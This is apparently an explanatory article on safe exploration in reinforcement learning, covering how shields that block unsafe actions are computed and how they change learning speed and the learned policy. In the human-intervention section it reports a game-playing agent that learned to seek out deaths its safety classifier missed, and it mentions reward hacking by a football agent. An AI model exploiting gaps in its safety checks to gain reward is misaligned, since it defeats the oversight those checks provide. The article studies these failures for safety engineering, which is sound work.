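# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: how blocking unsafe actions affects learning speed and the learned policy

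## Reinforcement learning, exploration and blocked actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards the actions that earned the most reward. Mistakes in a video game waste only computing time, but a robot, car or drone can do real damage before it has learned anything. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to prevent that damage. One way is to add a shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. Because a shield changes what the agent experiences, it can also change how fast the agent learns and which behaviour it ends up with.

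### How the agent learns

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the current state and action alone, and not on the route the agent took to get there. The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: the probability of each action in each state. What the agent tries to maximise is the return,

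$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

in which later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, in an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field.

The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

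$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_0 \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

For the best possible policy these values satisfy a recursive equation, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

An agent that had $Q^*$ would only need to pick the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning estimates it from experience. The algorithm keeps a table of guesses and, after each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, moves one entry towards a better guess, by an amount that depends on a learning rate $\eta$:

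$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Big)$$

The new entry is a weighted average of the old estimate and the estimate from the latest step. Here $b$ ranges over the actions available in $s'$.

In a small example adapted from *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can move up or down a vertical corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top. The episode ends when the agent reaches either the goal below cell 3, which gives a reward of 1, or the pit above cell 1, which gives no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a learning rate of 1 and all action values starting at 0, moving down from cell 3 has a value of 1 after the first success. The value of moving down from cell 2 rises to 0.9 in the next episode, and the value of moving down from cell 1 rises to 0.81 in the one after that, so the reward spreads backwards one cell at a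 time. Moving up from cell 1 is worth 0 because it ends in the pit.

The other large family of methods does without the table and adjusts the policy directly. Here the policy is a function with parameters $\theta$, usually a neural network, and the algorithm follows the gradient of the expected return $J(\theta)$. Up to a constant factor, the policy gradient theorem gives this gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

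REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, runs an episode and then makes each action it took more probable in proportion to the return that followed. Most implementations first subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average return from that state, so that an action becomes more probable only if its return exceeds the baseline.

The two families differ in which actions they can learn from, and this matters for shields. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from steps chosen by an older policy, a human or another program, as long as the record shows which action the environment received. The basic policy gradient is on-policy. The expectation in its formula is over actions picked by the current policy, so the formula doesn't describe the data if something else picked them.

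### Why exploration is dangerous

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find a better one, so it has to try others. Under the most common method, called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes its highest-rated action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a random one with probability $\epsilon$. The proof that tabular Q-learning finds $Q^*$ assumes that the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, including the pairs that end in the pit. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, the corridor agent steps into the pit on 5 per cent of its visits to cell 1, and it continues to do so long after its table is correct, unless the programmer lowers $\epsilon$ over time.

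Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a fall does. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that almost all exploration guarantees assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Under that assumption, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake, but a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover from a crash. Unlike an epsilon-greedy agent, a human beginner with a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down again, and for a long time stays low enough that it would land in one piece if the power were cut.

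Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience so far distinguishes them. If the agent avoids either action, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries the wrong one, it can't recover. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good outcome here without outside help. Someone can put the agent back at the start after a failure, give it knowledge in advance, or answer its questions. Plaut and colleagues choose the last of these and let their agent consult a mentor in unfamiliar situations. A shield provides knowledge in advance, because someone has already worked out which actions to rule out.

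Much of the research on shields uses simulators, where a crash only ends the episode and the next one begins, so the Heaven or Hell problem does not arise. The reasons to block actions in a simulator are that it may save training time and that the trained agent may later have to work in an environment that cannot be reset.

### Penalise, constrain or block

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, groups safe reinforcement learning methods by whether they change the reward, add a second cost function, or block unsafe actions.

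The easiest method is to change the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever the agent does something unsafe. Suppose a shortcut brings in 1 extra point of reward and ends in a crash one time in a hundred. Ignoring discounting and the reward lost when a crash ends the episode, the shortcut still increases the expected reward if the penalty is below 100, and the designer has to know this when choosing the penalty. The agent also has to crash to learn about the penalty. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list further problems. A hand-written reward may overlook a detail that the agent then exploits, a policy trained on a correct reward can still fail in states unlike those in its training, and an agent may learn to be safe while ignoring its task. Extra reward terms can also change the best policy in ways nobody intended. A football-playing agent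 that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Terms of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a safety penalty is generally not of this form and is often meant to change the best policy.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps safety out of the reward. Each step carries a separate cost $c_t$, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit $d$:

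$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, then (without discounting) a limit of 0.01 on the expected cost permits one crash per hundred episodes on average. The designer no longer has to guess how much reward should offset a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar constraint, which requires the agent to be able to return home with at least a chosen probability whenever somebody recalls it. However, a limit on the expected cost applies to the final policy. Krasowski and colleagues class most such methods as soft constraints because the agent can still try any action while it learns, and they warn that it can be unsafe, especially at the beginning. These methods need no model of the environment, since the agent also learns about safety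 from experience, and they are a good choice where an unsafe action does little damage.

A shield blocks individual actions, starting from the first step of training. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid every failure state after taking it, so an action can be unsafe even if it doesn't cause a failure immediately. When a driver accelerates towards a wall, for example, the unsafe action is the one after which braking can no longer prevent a crash. Identifying unsafe actions requires a model of at least the safety-relevant part of the environment. A permissive shield blocks only unsafe actions, while a conservative shield also blocks some safe ones.

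Judging actions one at a time has a known weakness, because an action's danger can depend on what the agent does next and how often. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small process in which the same first action belongs both to a policy that gets home with probability 0.8 and to a policy that is certain to end in a trap. They conclude that safety is a property of policies rather than individual actions. A shield that allows no risk avoids this problem by blocking every risky action, but it also blocks the policy that usually gets home. A shield that allows small risks has to account for how they add up.

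There are several places to put the block. Write $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the actions that the shield permits in state $s$.

- Masking removes the unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses, so that the agent picks only from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. Other names are preemptive shielding and pre-shielding.
- Replacement lets the agent choose freely and, if the choice is unsafe, executes some action from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ in its place. The substitute may be a random safe action or the output of a fallback controller. Other names are post-posed shielding and post-shielding.
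- Projection is replacement by the nearest safe action, $\arg\min_{\hat a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \text{dist}(a,\hat a)$, and it suits continuous actions such as a steering angle, for which "nearest" has a clear meaning.

Suppose a car must not steer by more than 20 degrees at its current speed, and the agent driving it would otherwise steer by 30. Under masking, the agent can only choose angles up to 20. Under replacement and projection, the agent can still propose 30, but the car does something else. With replacement it might brake in a straight line, and with projection it steers by 20. All three methods keep the car on the road, but they give the agent different experiences to learn from.

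### Measuring learning speed

Claims that a shield "speeds up learning" can mean several things. Transfer learning, which studies how experience with one task helps an agent learn another, provides terms for telling them apart. Its researchers compare learning curves with and without help, and shielded and unshielded learning can be compared in the same way. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe five measures, of which jump-start and asymptotic performance matter most here. Jump-start is the gain in performance before any learning has taken place. Asymptotic performance is the return at which the agent settles after long training. The convergence rate is how much experience the agent needs before its performance stops improving. Taylor and Stone do not use that name; their nearest measure is time to threshold, the training an agent needs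 to reach a level of performance fixed beforehand.

These measures can rank the same agents differently. Suppose a shielded agent starts at a return of 20, reaches 90 after 10,000 episodes and settles at 95, while an unshielded one starts at −50, reaches 90 after 30,000 episodes and settles at 97. The shield gives a jump-start of 70 points and cuts the time to reach 90 by two thirds, but it lowers the final return by 2 points. If the threshold were 96 instead of 90, the shielded agent would never reach it.

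Taylor and Stone acknowledge such weaknesses. The jump-start measures the agent's performance before it has learned anything, so it doesn't measure learning. Asymptotic performance is hard to establish because one can seldom be sure that a curve has flattened, and time to threshold depends on an arbitrary number. Their remaining measures are the total reward over the whole of training and the relative gain in that total. Adding a constant to every episode's reward changes the relative gain, even though the agents behave exactly as before. Penalties for failure create a related problem for shields. If the penalty for each crash is 100 points and only the unshielded agent crashes, much of the gap between the curves reflects the choice of 100. In transfer learning, one can either include or exclude the time spent on the earlier task, and the same choice arises for the work of building a shield.

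*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents a training technique that is unrelated to the jump-start measure described above. An existing policy, the guide, acts for the first $h$ steps of each episode, and the learning agent takes over from the state the guide has reached. At first $h$ covers the whole episode, and it shrinks to zero as the learner improves. The method blocks no actions, so after the handover the learner can take any action, including a disastrous one.

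### What "bias" can mean

People who worry that a shield biases the agent may mean different things by "bias", and the corridor example helps distinguish them. Suppose a shield blocks the agent from moving up from cell 1 into the pit.

Blocking actions can lower the best return an agent can attain but cannot raise it, because a shielded agent has fewer ways to behave. In the corridor, the block does not lower the best return, since moving up from cell 1 was worth 0 and moving down is worth 0.81. If the pit held a reward of 5, the same block would lower it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that an algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes also converges behind a fixed shield, because the shield and environment together form another Markov decision process. However, the agent then finds the best policy of that new process, which may be worse than the original's best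 policy.

Blocking may also distort the agent's learning updates. For example, suppose the agent proposes moving up from cell 1 and a replacement shield moves it down instead. If the program records the step under "up", Q-learning will raise the value of moving up from 0 towards 0.81, the value of moving down. That value is correct for proposing "up" while the shield is in place, but wrong for actually moving up in the corridor. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield chose.

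The agent with the false entry rates up and down equally in cell 1, so without the shield it walks into the pit half the time if it breaks ties at random. An agent with correct updates can also walk into the pit. Under masking, it never moves up from cell 1, so the entry for that action keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the agent still moves down when the shield is removed. But some programmers start every entry high, say at 1, to encourage exploration. That agent can reach the best return behind its shield, with correct values for every action it was allowed to take, but it will step into the pit on its first visit to cell 1 without the shield, because 1 is more than 0.81, its value for moving down.

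## How a shield decides which actions are unsafe

In the corridor example, a shield can identify the unsafe action by looking one step ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a car heading for a cliff. There the shield has to look further ahead and find every state from which braking can no longer stop the car in time.

### Working backwards from failure

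A small version of the car problem shows how to find these states. The car moves along a row of cells towards the edge at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step the driver can change the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. Let $(v,d)$ stand for a car with speed $v$ and $d$ free cells in front of it.

Suppose the car is at $(2,3)$ and the driver accelerates to 3. The car ends the step on the last of its three free cells, so a shield that checks only one step ahead would allow the action. But the driver can now only slow down to 2, and the car goes over the edge in the next step.

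The standard method, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes, starts from the failures and works backwards. It keeps a list of dangerous states, which at first contains only the failure states. Each round adds every state in which all of the agent's actions can lead to a state already on the list. The method stops after a round that adds nothing. For the car, it goes as follows:

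| Round | States added | What happens if the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(3,1)$ | The car still goes over the edge in this step |
| 2 | $(3,2)$ | The car reaches $(2,0)$, which is already on the list |
| 3 | none | |

The states that are never added to the list form the safe set, and an action is safe if it keeps the car in that set. Accelerating from 2 to 3 is therefore safe only with at least six free cells, because the car covers three cells in that step and another three while braking to a stop.

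In symbols, let $D_0$ be the set of failure states. Each round computes

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : \text{for every action } a \text{ there is an } s' \in D_k \text{ with } p(s'\mid s,a) > 0\}$$

until $D_{k+1} = D_k$. The safe set $W$ contains all the states outside this final $D_k$, and the safe actions are

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : s' \in W \text{ for every } s' \text{ with } p(s'\mid s,a) > 0\}$$

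The car always goes where the driver sends it, but the formulas also cover environments in which an action has several possible outcomes. An action is unsafe if any of its possible outcomes is bad, however unlikely that outcome is. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone in a southwest wind. From one cell of its map, the drone can fly north or east, and in both cases the wind may push it into a building. The cell is dangerous even though the drone would usually fly north without crashing. The calculation treats the wind as an opponent in a game, which is why game theorists call the safe set the winning region.

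With finitely many states, the method finishes in time proportional to the number of states and transitions. The shield always leaves the agent at least one action, because a state with no safe action would have been added to the list in some round. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield is permissive, meaning that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a failure whatever the agent did afterwards. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the safe set and safe actions in the same way for continuous states, which cannot be listed one by one.

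### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry, so the model requires the level to stay between 1 and 99 litres. The agent's task is to save energy, and it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield's model can leave out the heater because it doesn't affect safety.

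In the worst case for overflow, 2 litres flow in every second and nothing flows out. A level of 98 litres is then dangerous if the valve has to stay open for one more second, 96 litres if it has to stay open for two, and 94 litres if it has to stay open for three. Opening the valve at 93 litres brings the tank to 99 at most, but opening it at 94 could bring the tank to 100, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres.

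The lower limit follows in the same way. Once the agent closes the valve, it must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out, so the agent may close it only when the tank holds at least 4 litres. If the level falls to 1 litre, the shield forces the valve open. At least as much water then flows in as out, so the level can't fall further.

Whether a state is safe depends on the water level, the valve's position and the time since the valve last moved. With the valve open, for example, 97 litres is safe if the valve can close in one second but dangerous if it has to stay open for two. The model therefore combines all three factors, which gives 602 states.

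### Allowing a small risk

If every state carries some chance of failure, however small, the backward calculation marks every state as unsafe and leaves no safe actions. For example, a drone whose sensors occasionally fail could never take off. A probabilistic shield instead computes the probability that an action leads to failure and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the $\epsilon$ of epsilon-greedy exploration).

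The probability depends on what the agent does after the action. The usual choice is to assume the safest possible behaviour from then on, and to count only failures within the next $h$ steps. Let $m_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of failure within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 in failure states, and $m_0(s) = 0$ in all others. For the rest,

$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\, m_{h-1}(s'), \qquad m_h(s) = \min_a \text{risk}_h(s,a)$$

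The shield permits action $a$ if $\text{risk}_h(s,a) \le \epsilon$. In states where no action meets this threshold, the software library from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) permits only the actions with the lowest risk. The designer can also specify an emergency action, such as braking or landing.

Suppose the wind diverts the drone in 5 per cent of its steps, and flying north from the dangerous cell is harmless unless the wind diverts it. Flying east from that cell always ends in a building, so the lowest achievable risk there is 0.05. From the next cell to the west, flying east takes the drone to the dangerous cell with probability 0.95 and, we assume, to a harmless cell otherwise, so the risk is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. A threshold of 0.05 permits this action, but a threshold of 0.03 blocks it, and the drone then cannot collect any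 reward on that route.

The shield looks only $h$ steps ahead because even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty over unlimited time. Designers may set $h$ to the length of a mission or the life of a battery. If $h$ is too short, the shield misses dangers that lie further ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an agent that chooses one of two roads and must follow it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other offers more reward but may lead to failure. With horizons of 6 to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe with horizons of 100 steps or more.

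### Why small risks add up

A threshold on single actions doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode to the same number. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains this with a small process in which the probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 0.1. Action A is the cautious choice and action B the risky one, and a policy meets the requirement if it takes B at most once. The agent has taken one step, and the question is whether the shield should now permit B. There are three options:

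- Permit B, because the agent can still meet the requirement if it takes A from then on.
- Permit B only if the agent did not take it in the previous step.
- Never permit B.

The probabilistic shield described above follows the first option. It guarantees that after each permitted action the agent can still continue at low risk over the next $h$ steps, but it doesn't force the agent to do so. Suppose action B causes a failure with probability 0.08 and action A never does. The threshold then allows B at every step, and an agent that takes it four times fails with probability $1 - 0.92^4$, or about 0.28.

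Never permitting B avoids this, but in other environments the same rule would block every action, even though safe policies exist. A shield that permits B once must keep a record of the risks the agent has already taken. According to the article, such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of earlier risks even when those risks caused no harm.

A record does not fully solve the problem either. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit and avoid interfering with any safe policy. In the paper's example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a harmless action and one that leads to certain failure. If the limit is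 0.5, a safe policy may take the fatal action in one of the rooms but not in both. When the agent tries to take the fatal action in one room, the shield cannot tell what it would have done in the other. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, but permitting it in both rooms lets the probability of failure rise to 1.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that enforce the limit and permit as much as they can. Their method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and then goes through a log of choices the agent wanted to make. It permits each choice if the worst case over a whole run stays within the limit. The order of the log affects which safe policies the final shield permits.

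They tested the method on an agent that manages the power supply of a device and had learned to ignore safety. Without a shield, the agent failed with probability 0.479, far above the limit of 0.01. A shield that only checked how much risk each action added blocked almost nothing and left the probability at 0.479. Their shield reduced it to 0.010 while permitting 79.2 per cent of the agent's choices. A shield that allowed no risk at all permitted only slightly fewer, 77.1 per cent.

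### Shields for large and continuous problems

All of these calculations need an entry for every state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. But a drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation take twelve numbers to describe, and with only ten possible values for each, there are a trillion states. For continuous problems, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) puts the limit of grid-based solvers at six state variables. Problems beyond these limits need an approximation.

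One approach replaces the list of dangerous states with a safety value function. The designer first defines a margin $\ell(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in failure states. The value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will encounter from then on if it acts as safely as possible. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $f(s,a)$, this value satisfies

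$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}$$

This resembles the Bellman equation for rewards, but it takes a minimum instead of a sum, because a safe stretch of road later does not make up for a crash. In the car example, let the margin be the number of free cells, counted as negative beyond the edge. The state $(3,2)$ has a value of −1 because the car ends up one cell past the edge even under full braking. The state $(3,3)$ has a value of 0. The shield permits an action if the next state has a value of at least 0.

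A neural network can learn this function from the same kind of experience as an ordinary value function, and *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train their networks backwards from the end of the time horizon, one interval at a time, and assume the worst possible disturbances. Their method handled test problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a shield in simulation for racing cars, and it prevented collisions on a physical model car.

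The drawback is that the network's errors can put unsafe states into the safe set, as *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) points out. Jang and Xiao note that mistaking a safe state for an unsafe one only reduces performance, while the opposite mistake is the one a shield is meant to prevent. Standard training doesn't favour one mistake over the other. Their method rewards the network for a large safe set but penalises it wherever that set violates a condition that every truly safe set of this kind must meet. The resulting shields led to almost no collisions in their tests, but the mathematical guarantee holds only if the learned function meets the condition everywhere, which training can't ensure.

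Another approach is to run a model of the environment forward before each action, to see what would happen if the agent took the action and a fallback policy, such as full braking, then took over. If the simulated car stops without hitting anything, the shield permits the action. Oh and colleagues list such forward simulation among the main types of safety filter. It needs no table or trained network because it examines only the current state. However, it tests only one way of escaping, so it is conservative unless the fallback policy is the best one available. For example, a shield with a braking fallback blocks an action that would leave the car able to avoid an obstacle by swerving but not by braking. When the environment is uncertain, a single simulated run is not enough, and the check has to cover the worst disturbances.

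### Learning from human interventions

Sometimes nobody can write down a model or a margin, but people can still recognise danger. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block its catastrophic actions. They then trained a neural network on the records to predict which actions the human would block, and this classifier replaced the human as the shield. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless intervention, they set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe if possible, accepting that it would also block some harmless actions.

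The researchers defined the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own barriers. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Road Runner, where the agent must not lose a life on the first level, it reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Road Runner was harder partly because dying at the right moment lets the agent replay the first level and collect more points. An early version of the classifier worked well until the agent, after 16 million frames, learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The classifier missed the danger, presumably because nothing in its training data looked similar. A learning agent can thus end up seeking out unsafe actions that its shield fails to block when those actions lead to reward. Saunders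 and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

The method also depends on the human's foresight. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to plan ahead. In the example of the car and the cliff, the overseer would have to recognise the point of no return.

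The human's time is another limit. For Pong, the classifier needed about 120 examples of catastrophic actions. At first, one observation in 166 showed a catastrophic action, and the human took 0.8 seconds over each observation, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, only about one observation in 100,000 showed one, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. A later study, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), obtained classifiers about 20 per cent more accurate by having the human oversee an agent that plans with a model of its environment.

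### When the model is uncertain

Every shield depends on someone supplying information about danger, as a model, a margin or a set of examples. If that information is wrong, the shield can misclassify actions. Suppose the valve in the water tank lets in up to 3 litres per second, but the shield was built for a maximum of 2. The shield would still let the agent open the valve when the tank holds 93 litres, and the tank could overflow within three seconds.

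A designer who is unsure about the valve can set its maximum flow to 3 litres per second in the model. The shield then blocks opening it above 90 litres instead of 93. If the true maximum is 2, the agent unnecessarily loses three litres of usable range. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a model to err in this direction by including events that never happen, but it must include every event that can.

When risk is estimated from data, a shield's decision can depend on how it handles uncertainty. Brorholt and colleagues consider an action whose estimated risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent when the limit is 20 per cent. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. The cautious shield therefore treats an untried action much like one known to be dangerous, and blocking it prevents the agent from gathering the data that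 would show whether it is safe. This is a particular problem for shields that are recomputed during training.

Brorholt and colleagues found that cautious risk estimates did not always produce safer policies in a simulated task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane. The agent had found a mediocre route early and gathered a lot of data about it, so that route's estimated risk had a narrow range. Less familiar routes had wide ranges and therefore looked riskier. The shield then kept the agent on the mediocre route, even where a safer one may have existed.

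## Why removing unsafe actions can speed up learning

Removing unsafe actions can speed up learning mainly because episodes no longer end early. Having fewer actions to choose from also helps, but only a little on its own. Agents that use neural networks can benefit in another way. A longer version of the corridor shows how large each effect can be.

An agent walks along a ledge of ten cells, starting in the first. In every cell it can move forward, stay where it is or step off. Stepping off ends the episode. The tenth forward move takes the agent to the goal, which also ends the episode and earns the only reward, 1. A shield blocks stepping off in all ten cells and permits the other two actions.

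### Fewer actions to compare

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each cell, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such policies without the shield and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with it. Only the policy that moves forward in every cell earns the reward. An agent that tested whole policies in random order would find that policy after about 29,500 tests on average without the shield, and about 500 with it.

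Q-learning estimates a value for each state-action pair rather than evaluating each of the 59,049 policies separately. What the agent learns about moving forward from cell 7 applies to every policy that makes that move, which is a third of them. The shield reduces the number of pairs only from 30 to 20.

The theory of sample complexity, which asks how much experience an algorithm needs for a given accuracy, also counts pairs. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, consider a learner with a simulator that can start from any state and return a random next state for any action. They prove that estimating all $N$ action values to within a margin of error $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, takes a number of samples proportional to

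$$\frac{N}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

This many samples are enough for a simple algorithm that samples every state-action pair equally often, and in the hardest environments no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With $\delta = 0.05$ and the constants from the upper bound, going from 30 pairs to 20 cuts the number of samples by 36 per cent. The discount factor $\gamma$, which the shield does not change, has a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 1,000.

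The ledge is an easy environment by this standard. Every action always has the same result, so a learner designed to use this fact would need to try each pair only once, for a total of 30 tries without the shield and 20 with it. This again assumes a simulator that can start in cell 10, whereas an ordinary agent has to walk there.

### Surviving long enough to find the reward

A Q-learning agent whose action values all start at 0 and which breaks ties at random picks each action with probability 1/3 until it earns its first reward. Whenever it leaves a cell, it is equally likely to step off or move forward, so it reaches the goal with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or in one episode out of 1,024. Half of all episodes end in the first cell, and the average episode lasts just under three steps, so the agent needs 3,069 steps on average to reach its first reward. If stepping off is blocked, every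 episode reaches the goal, and the agent needs only 20 steps on average, two in each of the ten cells.

The difference the shield makes grows quickly with the length of the ledge. On a ledge of $n$ cells, the average is $3(2^n - 1)$ steps without the shield and $2n$ with it. For 20 cells, that is more than 3 million steps compared with 40. The shorter list of actions still removes only a third of the state-action pairs.

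The agent learns nothing from these falls, because stepping off earns 0, which is already its estimated value. Even after the agent finds the reward, each success passes the value back by only one cell, as in the three-cell corridor. The first success raises only the value of moving forward from cell 10. To pass this value on to cell 9, the agent has to make nine forward moves again without stepping off, which takes another 512 episodes on average. Cell 8 then requires eight such moves. In all, the agent needs 2,046 episodes on average to learn which way to go from the first cell, while the shielded agent needs ten.

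Real environments can be harder to explore, because a mistake may not end the episode at once. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) call a state a "dead end" if the agent will reach a bad ending from it whatever it does, possibly after many more steps. They use the term "bridge effect" for environments with many dead ends and a distant reward, and note that conventional exploration then often takes a prohibitive number of steps. Suppose stepping off the ledge led into a side passage where the agent wandered for 50 steps before the episode ended. The average time to the first reward would rise from 3,069 steps to 54,219, while the shielded agent would still need only 20.

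In a deterministic environment, dead ends are the same states that the backward calculation for a shield marks as dangerous. Fatemi and colleagues find them without a model by having the agent learn an additional value function from experience. A later study, *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), defines such a function using a reward of −1 for a bad ending, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. An action's optimal value is then the negative of the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending after taking it. On the ledge, stepping off has a value of −1 and the other two actions have a value of 0. Fatemi and colleagues use their function to cap the probability of each action during exploration, so the agent can keep its usual exploration method but try dangerous actions less often. The function's accuracy depends on the experience it is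 learned from. When the researchers in the medical study stopped training early in a small test environment, their method missed some of the dead ends.

An agent can also waste time in places where nothing bad happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment with three regions. Region A is harmless, but the agent can never reach the goal from it. Region B always leads to the goal. Region C has a small probability of a disaster with a large negative reward. The agent should always enter B, but an agent that starts by choosing at random does so in only a third of its episodes. If no disaster happens on its first visits to C, it will take a long time to learn to avoid that region. If the routes to the goal are shorter in C than in B, the reward also spreads back to the start sooner, and C may look better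 for a while.

The shields that Carr and colleagues use must prevent disasters and keep the agent able to reach the goal with certainty, so they block A as well as C. A shield that only prevented disasters would leave A open, and a randomly exploring agent would still waste half of its episodes there. Even the stricter shield can't force the agent to make progress. On the ledge, it would let an agent stay in one cell forever, and the agent is guaranteed to reach the goal only if it keeps trying every permitted action.

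### Interference in shared networks

A Q-learning table has a separate entry for each state-action pair, so a fall from cell 3 doesn't affect what the agent does in cell 4. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so what the agent learns in one state can affect what it does in others, even where it is wrong.

Suppose the goal is now a platform beside cell 10, and the agent has to step off to reach it. In the other nine cells, stepping off still ends the episode without a reward. The agent has plenty of time to learn to avoid stepping off before it first reaches cell 10, so by then it may almost never try the one action it needs. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They call an action invalid in a state if it is unsafe there or cannot work, such as opening a door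 where there is none.

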